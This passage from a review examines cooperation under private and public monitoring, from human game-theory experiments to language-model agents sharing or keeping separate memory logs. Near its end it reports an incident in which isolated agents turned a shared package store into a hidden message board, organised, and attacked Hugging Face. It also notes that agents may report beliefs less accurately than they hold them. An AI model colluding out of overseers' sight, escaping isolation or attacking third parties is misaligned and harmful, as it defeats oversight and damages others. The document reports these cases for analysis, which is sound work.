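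Aoyagi and colleagues and Fudenberg and colleagues emphasise strategies that wait before punishing. Kayaba and colleagues argue that random forgiveness is at least as common, and that earlier studies missed it because they tested few or no random strategies. Their own list includes many versions of generous tit-for-tat, with the probability of cooperating after each signal ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth.

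| Type of strategy | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| Strategies that wait for several bad signals | 37.5% | 21.0% |
| Equilibrium retaliation intensity | 13.1% | 4.6% |

The last row gives the share of subjects whose estimated strategy responded to the last signal about as strongly as the generous tit-for-tat equilibrium requires. Even if most people forgive at random, few do so at the equilibrium rate. When signals were 70 per cent accurate, 64 per cent of subjects responded to the last signal too weakly for this equilibrium or not at all.

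The estimates do not clearly show how common each kind of leniency is. The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant at 90 per cent accuracy (p = 0.26) and is only marginally significant at 70 per cent (p = 0.097). At 90 per cent accuracy, the most common individual strategy, with an estimated share of 15.6 per cent, combined both kinds of leniency. Subjects using it waited for two bad signals in a row and then defected only half the time.

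The lists of strategies also affect the answer. Aoyagi and colleagues included no random strategies, so their method has to classify random forgiveness as mistakes or as a strategy that waits. Kayaba and colleagues did not include the counting rule, which was the most common cooperative strategy in the other experiment. Someone using that rule defects after some bad signals and not others, depending on the score, so the choices can look random to a researcher who considers only the last signal. Kayaba and colleagues' list also gives random strategies more chances to fit a subject's choices, since it contains 45 combinations of probabilities, including those that ignore the signal, and only 12 strategies that wait.

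Researchers could test this by applying a single list that includes both kinds of strategy to both data sets. Aoyagi and colleagues have made their data public.

The theory of review strategies suggests that people should rely on longer histories when each signal is less informative. Neither Kayaba and colleagues nor Fudenberg and colleagues found this. In both experiments, the estimated share of strategies that wait was somewhat lower when there was more noise.

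### When private signals do reduce cooperation

In both experiments, cooperating gave the partner more than it cost, 3.8 times as much in New York and 5.5 times as much in Tokyo. *Private monitoring revisited* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) compared perfect, public and private monitoring with several sets of payoffs. Subjects cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when the ratio of benefit to cost was low. In those games, their strategies were also more lenient and more forgiving with public signals. A shared history may therefore matter most when people have less reason to cooperate, and the similar cooperation rates in New York may not carry over to such games.

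Noise can also matter when people have to infer actions from their payoffs. Evans and Sesmero, in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found less cooperation with noisy payoffs than with fixed ones. They suggest that subjects misread their partners' actions more often and so found it harder to punish the right actions. Their comparison changes both subjects' risk and their information, whereas Aoyagi and colleagues kept the risk constant.

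People may respond differently if they never find out which information was false. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, who occasionally falsified the payoffs that subjects saw. Subjects cooperated less when the experimenters did not reveal the falsifications afterwards.

Talking to the partner helps people cooperate, but how often they need to talk depends on the monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let subjects communicate under different monitoring structures. A conversation before the game led to very high cooperation at the start, and with perfect monitoring it stayed high without further talk. With noisy monitoring, cooperation remained stable only if subjects could talk before every round. They used these conversations to exchange private information, and their play became more lenient and forgiving.

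## Disagreement about reputations in groups

In a group, people also judge acts they had no part in. *Indirect reciprocity* means helping people who have a good reputation, which earns the helper a good reputation. The reward comes from third parties, so people can cooperate even if they rarely meet the same partner twice.

Most models use a donation game. In each round, a randomly chosen donor can pay a cost c to give a randomly chosen recipient a larger benefit b. Other members of the group watch and decide whether the donor is now good or bad. When they become donors, they help people they consider good and refuse the rest.

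Under *public assessment*, the whole group shares one opinion of each person, while under *private assessment* each member forms their own. Two people may then disagree about a donor because one of them missed or misread the donor's act, or because they already disagreed about the recipient.

### Norms for judging an act

A norm is a rule observers use to judge a donor. Under the four norms below, the judgment depends on what the donor did and whether the observer sees the recipient as good or bad.

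| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring is the group version of tit-for-tat. Under this rule, anyone who refuses to help a bad person becomes bad too, a weakness that Uchida and Sasaki (2013) explain in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. If observers sometimes misjudge someone, cooperation therefore falls to one half, as it does between two tit-for-tat players.

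Simple standing and stern judging avoid this by approving of people who refuse to help a bad person. Under public assessment, both sustain cooperation.

### One misjudgement under stern judging

Suppose everyone thinks well of everyone else, except that Dan has misread something Bob did and now thinks Bob is bad. Alice meets Bob while Carol and Dan watch.

| What Alice does | Carol, who thinks Bob is good | Dan, who thinks Bob is bad |
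|---|---|---|
| Helps Bob | Alice is good | Alice is bad |
| Refuses to help Bob | Alice is bad | Alice is good |

Whatever Alice does, Carol and Dan now disagree about her as well. If Alice helps Bob and Carol later helps Alice, Dan will decide that Carol is bad too. If Dan meets Bob, he will refuse to help, and everyone else will decide that Dan is bad.

Let D be the probability that two people disagree about a third. Under stern judging, two observers who make no mistakes disagree about a donor exactly when they disagreed about the recipient. Old disagreements therefore produce new ones at the same rate as they disappear. Mistakes add to them. If everyone sees every act and each observer reverses the verdict with probability μ, then after everyone has acted once, D becomes

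D′ = D + 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2D).

D stops changing only at one half, where two people agree as often as two coin tosses match. With μ = 0.05, D rises from 0 to 0.095 after everyone has acted once and to 0.44 after everyone has acted ten times.

Cooperation falls as people's opinions of each other diverge. A donor helps a recipient she thinks is good, so an observer approves of her only if he shares her opinion of the recipient. Once people agree only half the time, they approve of each other, and so help each other, only half the time.

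Uchida and Sasaki prove that this happens whenever observers sometimes make mistakes or miss some of the acts. In their simulation of 100 people, each act reached 99 per cent of the group and observers made mistakes 1 per cent of the time, but opinions were completely disordered after 5,000 acts, about 50 per person. If everyone sees every act and judges it correctly, the share of good opinions stays at 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the chance that a donor fails to give the help she intended. For ε = 0.1, that share is 91 per cent.

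### Which of the leading eight survive

Observers can also take the donor's earlier reputation into account. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all norms of this kind with two possible reputations, good and bad. They found eight, now known as the *leading eight*, that sustain cooperation under public assessment. Under all eight, anyone who helps a good person gets a good reputation, and anyone who refuses to help one gets a bad reputation. A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good. The norms differ in the three remaining cases.

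*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested each norm in a simulated population of 50. Each bystander saw an act with probability 0.9, and everyone who learned of an act misread it with probability 0.05. When a donor helped, the recipient gained five times what the donor gave up. Members could follow the norm, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy those with higher payoffs. The last column shows the average share of the population that followed the norm over time.

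| Norm | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Share following the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
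| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% |

L3 to L6 almost disappeared. Under these norms, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing to help one another. When defectors, unconditional helpers and followers of the norm each made up a third of the population, the followers considered 31 to 50 per cent of the defectors good, depending on the norm. This makes it hard for these norms to return once defectors have taken over.

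L8 survived half the time, but its followers considered everyone bad and never helped. L1 and L7 went through cycles in which unconditional helpers displaced the norm, defectors displaced the helpers, and the norm then returned.

Only consistent standing remained competitive. But cooperation among its followers fell below 70 per cent once the error rate exceeded 5 per cent, even though everyone saw every act. Some variants that differ from it in a single judgement could also displace it.

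Hilbe and colleagues also calculated what happens after a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the group always returns to full agreement. Under stern judging in a group of 50, it does so 98 per cent of the time. In the other 2 per cent of cases, the person who made the mistake ends up thinking everyone else is bad, and they all think the same of him.

The time to recover matters more. A group of 50 people takes about 50 acts to recover from one mistake under simple standing and about 175 under stern judging. In the simulations, about two people misread each act, so a group using stern judging would make nearly 400 new mistakes before it recovered from the first.

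### Why tolerance helps

Under simple standing, observers approve of anyone who helps, so Carol and Dan both approve when Alice helps Bob, even though they disagree about him. They can disagree about Alice only if she refuses or one of them makes a mistake.

In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) developed a way to calculate a person's *goodness*, the share of the group that thinks well of them. Under stern judging, everyone's goodness is close to one half. Under simple standing with an assessment error of 2 per cent, about 96 per cent of people have a goodness of 98 per cent. Another 2 per cent have a goodness of about 4 per cent, mostly because they refused to help someone nearly everyone else considered good. The group mostly agrees that these people are bad, but they can recover their reputation by helping someone.

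In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023), they used this method to test all 16 norms that depend only on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Only three can be evolutionarily stable:

- Simple standing, which keeps cooperation at about 1 − 2e when the assessment error e is small.
- Shunning, which is stable only in a narrow range of conditions and yields a cooperation rate of only about e when errors are rare.
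- Considering everyone bad, which yields almost no cooperation.

Stern judging is never stable, because its followers think as well of a constant defector as of one another.

The simple standing norm is stable only if the benefit of help is neither too small nor too large compared with its cost. With an assessment error of 10 per cent, it resisted every other norm when the benefit was three times the cost. When the benefit was 20 times the cost or more, people who approved of everyone could take over.

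Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, derive a much lower limit of about twice the cost when errors are rare. Suppose one person in a group that uses simple standing always helps. The others differ from her in two cases, which are about equally common:

- They refuse to help someone they have misjudged. This saves them c but ruins their reputation, so they later lose b.
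- They refuse to help someone who is widely considered bad. This saves them c and does not harm their reputation.

Refusing in both cases saves 2c and loses b, so the person who always helps does better if b is greater than 2c. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, simple standing can survive at higher ratios of b to c because people who approve of everyone also make assessment errors and sometimes refuse to help by mistake.

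This also helps to explain why simple standing failed in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. Their unconditional helpers never refused to help, and the benefit of help was five times its cost. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also note that they asked whether a few newcomers can spread in a very large population that already uses the norm, whereas Hilbe and colleagues simulated small populations in which any strategy could become dominant by chance. Simple standing can therefore be stable once established but hard to re-establish after defectors take over.

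### Gossip and agreement

Murase and Hilbe prove that norms requiring people to help the good and refuse the bad need some agreement about reputations to be evolutionarily stable. If only one randomly chosen person sees each act, people's opinions are independent, and no such norm is stable.

Suppose Alice meets Bob and only Carol is watching. Alice's reputation depends on what Carol thinks of Bob, but Alice cannot infer that from her own opinion of him. She therefore has no reason to base her decision to help him on that opinion. If helping improves her reputation enough to outweigh what she gives up, she should help everyone, and otherwise she should help nobody.

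The one partial exception is *generous scoring*, which forgives just enough refusals that helpers gain exactly as much as they give up by helping. Like the two-player generous rule, it leaves everyone indifferent between helping and refusing, so other strategies can spread by chance. The proof assumes at most two strategies in the population, and a mixture of several might still sustain cooperation.

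People can bring their opinions closer together by talking. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe reanalyse, people hear someone else's opinion of a third person and adopt it. Suppose gossip removes a share k of the disagreements that independent opinions would produce. Under stern judging, the share h of good opinions then satisfies

h = (1 − μ) − 2(1 − 2μ)(1 − k)h(1 − h).

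The last part of the formula is the approval donors lose because observers disagree with them about the recipient. The table gives the results for an assessment error of μ = 0.02. People help those they consider good, so h is also the cooperation rate.

| Disagreements removed by gossip | Cooperation under stern judging |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 96% |
| 100% | 98% |

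Gossip can also make stern judging stable. If the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up, helping the good and refusing the bad becomes the best way to act once gossip removes about 11 per cent of disagreements. If the recipient gains only twice what the helper gives up, gossip must remove about 27 per cent. These thresholds assume that everyone judges by the same norm, and a different norm might still be able to spread.

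Gossip works here even though it spreads mistaken opinions as readily as correct ones, because stern judging needs people to agree about Bob, whether or not they are right about him. The model assumes that people pass on their real opinions, which they may need a reason to do. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip strongly influenced what people believed even though they had all seen the same interaction.

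### Graded reputations and generosity

Another remedy is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a score. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) studies people who raise or lower each other's scores after each act and help anyone whose score is high enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 5 and people help anyone with at least 3. If Dan misreads one of Bob's acts and lowers his score from 5 to 4, Dan still helps Bob and still treats him as good when judging others. The disagreement affects nobody's behaviour, and Bob's next good act can remove it. Schmid and colleagues find that scores correct errors in this way and make four of the leading eight robust to private, unreliable information.

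Generosity helps two tit-for-tat players a lot, but it is less useful here. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of adding it to the leading eight norms. If people sometimes judge a bad person to be good at random, they disagree with others who don't do the same, and this added noise makes it easier for defectors to invade. If they sometimes help a bad person without changing their opinion, cooperation improves under a few norms but remains incomplete.

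### Missing information and punishment

Errors do much less damage when the group shares its opinions. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) gives the condition for simple standing and stern judging to sustain cooperation under public assessment. If observers reach the wrong verdict 5 per cent of the time, donors fail to give intended help 5 per cent of the time, and observers mistake 5 per cent of refusals for help, both norms sustain cooperation as long as the benefit of help is more than about 1.23 times its cost.

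Missing observations need not matter under public assessment. If the group sees only a quarter of all acts and otherwise keeps its old opinions, each act is a quarter as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but each reputation lasts four times as long. The two effects cancel out, provided people stay in the group long enough. Kim and Murase stress that this does not hold under private assessment, where people who see fewer acts in common agree less often.

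Reputations can also fade. Suppose the group knows a recipient's reputation only with probability q, and everyone agrees when it is unknown. To sustain full cooperation, people must help recipients whose reputation is unknown. A bad reputation then costs its owner help only when others know about it, so cooperation requires

qb > c.

If help is worth twice its cost c, people must know reputations more than half the time. Costly punishment can lower this threshold. Suppose donors can give up 0.5c to take 4c from a recipient known to be bad, as well as refusing to help. Someone whose bad reputation is known then loses 2c in help and 4c through punishment. This total loss of 6c lowers the threshold to one sixth.

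Punishment does the group little harm in this model because almost everyone keeps a good reputation. But if observers often judge wrongly, or donors often fail to give the help they intended, people punish so often that the group can end up worse off than if nobody ever helped. Kim and Murase leave open how unknown reputations and punishment would work under private assessment.

### Strangers who see only their own encounters

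Sometimes people know nothing about each other's reputations. Suppose the members of a group play the prisoner's dilemma in new random pairs every round, cannot recognise one another, and see only what their own partner does. A player cannot identify the person who defected against her, but she can punish the group by defecting against everyone she meets.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that *contagious punishment* can sustain cooperation. Each person cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against every later partner, and those partners start doing the same. Suppose ten people have the payoffs and discount factor of the running example and see their partners' actions perfectly. If one of them starts to defect in round 1, there are two defectors in round 2, usually four in round 3 and six or eight in round 4. The original defector gets an average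 payoff of 0.38, compared with 1 for cooperating.

It is hard to make the victims carry out the punishment. In round 2, the first victim knows that only she and the original defector have a reason to defect, so she will probably meet someone who is still cooperating. Defecting would gain her 0.36 in that round but spread the punishment faster and lower her later payoffs by 0.39, so she does better to cooperate once more. Kandori's solution requires the loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector to be large enough.

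Patience is part of the problem, as it was for Bhaskar and Obara. If δ were 0.8, the first victim would lose only 0.31 by spreading the punishment, so she would be willing to defect. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) removed the condition on ℓ by letting a public random event end the punishment for everyone at once. Without such an event, players can divide the rounds into separate games, a method Bhaskar and Obara later used for two players.

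Ending the punishment also makes cooperation less fragile. If ten players each misread their partner with probability 0.1, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them starts a false punishment in the first round. Under Kandori's rule, that punishment would spread to the whole group and never end. Ellison showed that groups able to end punishments stay close to full cooperation if mistakes are rare enough.

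Duffy and Ochs (2009) tested whether people cooperate in this way in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*. Some subjects kept the same partner for a whole repeated game, while others got a new random partner every round. Subjects with fixed partners learned to cooperate as they gained experience, but those with changing partners did not, even when they received some information about the person they were about to play.

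A single person who always defects is enough to set off contagious punishment. Aoyagi and colleagues classified 27 per cent of subjects with private signals and fixed partners as always defecting. If that share also applied to strangers, about 96 per cent of groups of ten would contain at least one such person, and contagious punishment would break out in those groups even if nobody misread anything.

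## AI agents with separate contexts and logs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action, such as running a job or sending a message, and receives the result as text. The model keeps no memory between calls. Before each call, the surrounding software combines the agent's instructions, recent events and stored notes into a *context*, the text the model takes as input. The agent can act only on what its context contains, so the context serves as its private history.

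According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early multi-agent systems mostly gave each agent its own memory and let the agents exchange messages. Later systems added central stores that all the agents could read. Two agents that interact repeatedly and keep separate memories are roughly like players under private monitoring.

### Four steps from an event to a decision

An event passes through four steps before it affects a later decision:

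1. *Return.* The environment sends each agent a result, such as a status message or an error code.
2. *Writing.* Each agent writes down what it takes the result to mean.
3. *Compression.* When the log gets too long, the software cuts old entries or the model replaces them with a summary.
4. *Retrieval.* Before a later decision, the agent searches its notes and reads the ones that match.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) describes agents of this kind that play the prisoner's dilemma and other classic games. The agents run on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In repeated games, each player writes a short summary of every game instead of keeping the full text, and stores the summary in its own database. It later retrieves the passages most relevant to its current situation. Huh and Mohapatra keep the databases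 separate so that players can have different information and develop different beliefs.

At each step, an error can affect both agents or only one.

| Step | Error that both agents share | Error that only one agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A faulty meter sends both the same wrong figure | A misleading warning reaches one agent |
| Writing | One agent keeps the log for both and misreads a message | One agent misreads a message in its own log |
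| Compression | Both rely on the same faulty summary | One agent's summary leaves out a doubt |
| Retrieval | Both searches miss the same entry | Only one search finds the entry |

Small errors add up over the four steps. If each step has a 3 per cent chance of turning a record of cooperation into a record of defection, and no later step corrects it, cooperation ends up recorded as defection about 11 per cent of the time. This is close to the 10 per cent signal error in the running example.

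### An illustration: one timeout and two records

In this invented example, agents A and B work for different teams and share 100 hours of computing time a day. They have agreed to use at most 50 hours each, so staying within the limit counts as cooperating and exceeding it counts as defecting. On Monday both stay within the limit, but a hardware fault takes several machines offline and one of A's jobs times out.

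| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Return | "Timed out waiting for a free machine" | "Job finished, 48 hours used" |
| Writing | "Job failed. B probably overran its share." | "Used 48 of 50 hours." |
| Compression | "B overran its share on Monday." | The software deletes Monday's routine entry |
| Retrieval | A finds the note about the overrun | B finds nothing unusual |

The message A received was accurate, but A guessed the cause wrong. Its summary then dropped the word "probably", so by Tuesday A's log recorded the guess as a fact.

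If both agents use tit-for-tat, A takes 60 hours on Tuesday. B sees its own job delayed and correctly records that A overran its share. B has no record of an earlier offence, so it treats Tuesday's overrun as unprovoked and retaliates on Wednesday. The two agents then alternate defections, like the tit-for-tat players described earlier.

By comparing the two logs, the agents could learn that they disagree, but not which of them is right. To find that out, they would need a source that neither of them wrote, such as the scheduler's record of the hardware fault.

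### One shared log with the same error rate

Now suppose both agents read a single log with a daily entry on each agent's usage, and each entry is wrong with probability 0.1. The log will still contain false reports of overruns, but B can now see when the log records an overrun by B.

If both use contrite tit-for-tat, B accepts that A may take extra hours, and then both comply again. As before, they cooperate 92 per cent of the time with a shared record and 50 per cent with separate records.

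B still loses computing time for an overrun that never happened. The shared log removes the disagreement but not the error, which only better measurement can reduce. For example, a log that also recorded hardware faults would have cleared B on Monday.

Agents benefit from a shared log only if their strategy uses it. Two agents that both use tit-for-tat, or both use the generous rule, cooperate just as often with separate logs as with a shared one.

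Even a shared log does not guarantee public monitoring, because each agent may search it separately. If two agents each find a given entry 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other, then in 32 per cent of cases one finds it and the other does not. The software can prevent this by placing the same recent entries in both contexts.

### Where the standard model fits badly

The figures above assume that every round brings a new signal, that errors in different rounds are independent and that the agents know the error rate. These assumptions are doubtful for agents that rely on written notes. The points below are inferences from the theory, and the numbers are calculations for the running example, not measurements of real agents.

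**A written error persists.** In the standard model, a player using the generous rule responds to a false bad signal only once, and forgives it 63 per cent of the time. But A's note about Monday stays in its log. If A reads the note on five different days and decides afresh each time whether to forgive, it has a 90 per cent chance of retaliating at least once. A lenient rule can therefore become harsh when an agent applies it to stored notes, unless the agent also records which notes it has already dealt with.

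The agent may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose A starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that B overran its share. One bad signal with an error rate of 10 per cent raises this to 50 per cent. If A's search returns both the note of that signal and a summary of the note, and A treats them as independent, its suspicion rises to 90 per cent.

Repeated errors also weaken the review strategies described earlier, which rely on false signals averaging out. The earlier example used a block of 100 rounds with a limit of 16 bad signals. If each misreading affects five entries in a row, the average number of false entries is still 10, but a steady cooperator exceeds the limit 13 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

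**Copies of one model may make the same mistakes.** Two agents that run on the same model may interpret an ambiguous message the same way, which would make their errors more correlated. Strong enough correlation can help agents coordinate punishments. However, two copies can make the same mistake about an event only if both receive information about it. In the quota example, B never saw the timeout message, so running both agents on the same model would not have made their records agree.

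Similar errors also make it harder to check an accusation. In the earlier example of conflicting reports, a bad signal from an independent observer raised the probability of a defection from 50 to 90 per cent. If the observer is a copy of A that repeats A's reading half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability rises to only 63 per cent.

**An agent may not know its error rate.** How strongly an agent should retaliate depends on how often its signals are wrong. If A assumes an error rate of 10 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent, B loses only half as much from expected retaliation as it gains from an overrun, so a selfish B would always overrun. Overestimating the error rate makes agents too harsh. If both assume 30 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent, their long-run cooperation rate falls from 95 to 82 per cent.

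The agent cannot work out the error rate from its own log alone. If 26 per cent of the entries about B are bad, the error rate could be 10 per cent, with B overrunning its share a fifth of the time, or it could be 26 per cent, with B always complying. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs some events whose true outcome it knows, such as test jobs with fixed usage.

### What experiments with language models have measured

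No published study appears to compare private with public noise among language-model agents, though some experiments cover parts of the problem. Experimenters usually give both players the same accurate history. For example, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which both players saw all past actions and payoffs. They added noise only to the artificial games they used to train a program to recognise strategies.

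#### Private logs in a security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents each chose in every period whether to attack or do nothing. An agent did best if it attacked a passive opponent, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while passive. A game ended after the first attack or after ten periods, but the agents did not know about the ten-period limit. Each agent had a private log of its own past moves, messages and reasoning. In one treatment, the agents also shared a public log of messages.

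GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games in each of four treatments, for a total of 320. War broke out in 65 per cent of the games with private logs alone and in 42.5 per cent of those with the message log. It broke out in 81.3 per cent of games with three agents, and in every game where two agents knew which period would be the last.

Reading the shared log can explain very little of the drop from 65 to 42.5 per cent. The agents couldn't read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, and nearly all the wars started in the first period. Games that ended in war averaged 0.02 peaceful periods before the war without the message log and 0.03 with it, or about one war in each treatment that started after the first period. The prospect of exchanging messages, or the change in the prompt, must have affected the agents' first move.

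Although their logs were private, the agents also had no chance to disagree about past actions. The first attack ended the game, so as long as play continued, both agents could infer that nobody had attacked. For the same reason, the experiment could not test forgiveness.

#### Different conclusions from an accurate history

Agents can also go wrong after they have retrieved an accurate record. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In one, the model repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The model saw the payoffs and every past action, and had to infer those probabilities.

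Sobotka and colleagues measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training *linear probes*, simple statistical predictors that estimate the hidden quantity from the model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five tasks. An agent may therefore report less accurate information about another agent than it holds internally, which would be a problem for schemes that rely on exchanging reports.

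The internal estimates had faults too, giving extra weight to the first and most recent observations and drifting away from Bayes' rule over longer games. The models also used these estimates poorly, since acting optimally on them would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games.

The study tested how a model interprets a history but did not test whether two models interpret the same history differently. If two agents start reading a shared log at different points, though, a bias towards the first entries could lead them to different conclusions. The main experiments used fairly small open models because the probes need access to a model's internal activity. The errors may be larger or smaller in the strongest current systems.

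#### The format of the history

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed agents the history of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates. In separate tests, they wrote the same instruction to be strategic and maximise payoff as prose, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

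Their companion paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the results for four models. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two formats when two copies of the same model played each other.

| Model | Format of the history | Format of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 77.7 |
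| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

All the effects of the instruction's format are statistically significant, but the history's format has a significant effect only for GPT-5.2. The estimate for Gemini is larger but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the test does not rule out a sizeable effect.

The history may have had little effect because it contained few defections to respond to. Ye and colleagues tested the history formats with the prose instruction, under which GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time. Both agents also received the same accurate history in the same format. The small effects therefore do not show that agents would keep cooperating if their records conflicted.

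The software in these experiments could also introduce implementation errors, because it recorded a defection if it could not read an agent's reply after one retry. If an agent chose to cooperate but formatted its answer badly, both agents would have seen a defection in the history.

#### Shared and private stores

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of shared and separate records. Four agents were given short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could save and look up values. Two of the agents each had half of the numbers needed for a joint answer. For example, one agent could calculate 34 from its half and the other could calculate 39, and the correct answer was 34 × 39 = 1,326. The agents did not know that other agents existed or that they shared the store.

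In the private version, the agents had the same instructions and tools, but each could see only its own entries. A second researcher repeated the experiment with separately written software. The table shows how many of 50 runs in the original software ended with both agents giving the correct joint answer.

| Condition | gpt-6-astra | gpt-5.4-mini | claude-sonnet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with an instruction to check again | 49 | 16 | 0 |
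| Shared store, without that instruction | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Private store, with the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared store that already contains both halves | 50 | 48 | 48 |

In the replication, gpt-6-astra succeeded in 47 of 50 runs with the shared store and in none with the private one. The drop to zero results largely from the design, because an agent with a private store could only guess the missing half. The experiment therefore measures the effect of missing information rather than noise, and the agents had nothing to gain by defecting.

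The results are more informative about where a shared record fails. Claude-sonnet-5's agents often failed to write to the store. In the first condition, its two interdependent agents saved a result in only 10 of 50 runs, although the model almost always used the other half when it was already there. Gpt-6-astra's agents failed mainly at retrieval. They all looked at the store once at the start, when it was still empty. Without the instruction to check again before submitting, the agents wrote less often, and none of the 100 interdependent agents listed the store's contents again after its partner had written something.

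Two agents that share a log can still have different information, even if every entry is correct. A single sentence in their instructions can determine whether they read the same entries.

### Who writes a shared log

If agents write the log entries themselves, they may have the incentives to lie described earlier. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which outsiders do not see their actions. Each agent posts a message about its opponent's action to a public log, where the opponent's future partners can read it. Those partners all see the same record, but it was written by an interested party.

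In the quota example, the scheduler could write the log instead. The outcome doesn't affect it, and it would record B's 48 hours without inferring why A's job failed. Any remaining errors would come from the scheduler and appear in the log that both agents see.

Agents can also exchange the original messages they received from the environment. If the scheduler signs its messages, an agent cannot alter them without detection, so the agents don't have to rely on unverifiable claims, as players who can only announce their signals must. An agent could still hide a message that counts against it, unless the other agent knows that such a message must exist.

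### Who can alter it

The store used by Abrahamsson and colleagues did not record which agent had written an entry, and any agent could overwrite it. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One saved 52 but later read back the other's 77. It noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52.

That agent could repeat its own calculation, but Agent A in the quota example has no comparable way to check a note about B's usage. When Abrahamsson and colleagues placed the missing halves in the store in advance, without naming an author, the agents nearly always used them. Those values were correct, so the experiment does not show whether agents would notice a false one.

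Agents running one smaller model, gpt-5-nano, often overwrote each other's entries by accident in a version of the experiment with different wording. There were 76 cases in which an agent read an entry last written by another agent. In 61 of them, the reader had earlier saved its own value under the same name, often a generic one such as "calc" or "temp".

Software can prevent such losses by adding corrections as new entries instead of replacing old ones, and by recording each entry's author, time and source. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a memory service that tracks where entries came from, which version is current and who may read them. The service is meant to prevent information leaks, the spread of outdated entries, lasting contradictions and the loss of an entry's origin. The paper tests its own service, MemClaw.

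### What it exposes

A shared log is also a communication channel, even if its designers didn't intend it to be one. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software packages, turned part of it into a message board and used it to organise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents on the board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

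Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend dividing shared stores into named sections, one for each agent, and recording how agents use the stores. Complete separation would remove the common record that helps agents recover from a false accusation. A compromise is to let each agent read the entries about their agreement but not the rest of the other's notes.

Accurate information about the agreement can help an agent cheat, as it can in a cartel. A live display of B's usage would show A when B has hours to spare, and A could then exceed its share without delaying B's jobs. The scheduler could hide that opportunity by publishing each day's figures only after the day ends, which would still let the agents settle Monday's timeout before planning Tuesday's jobs.
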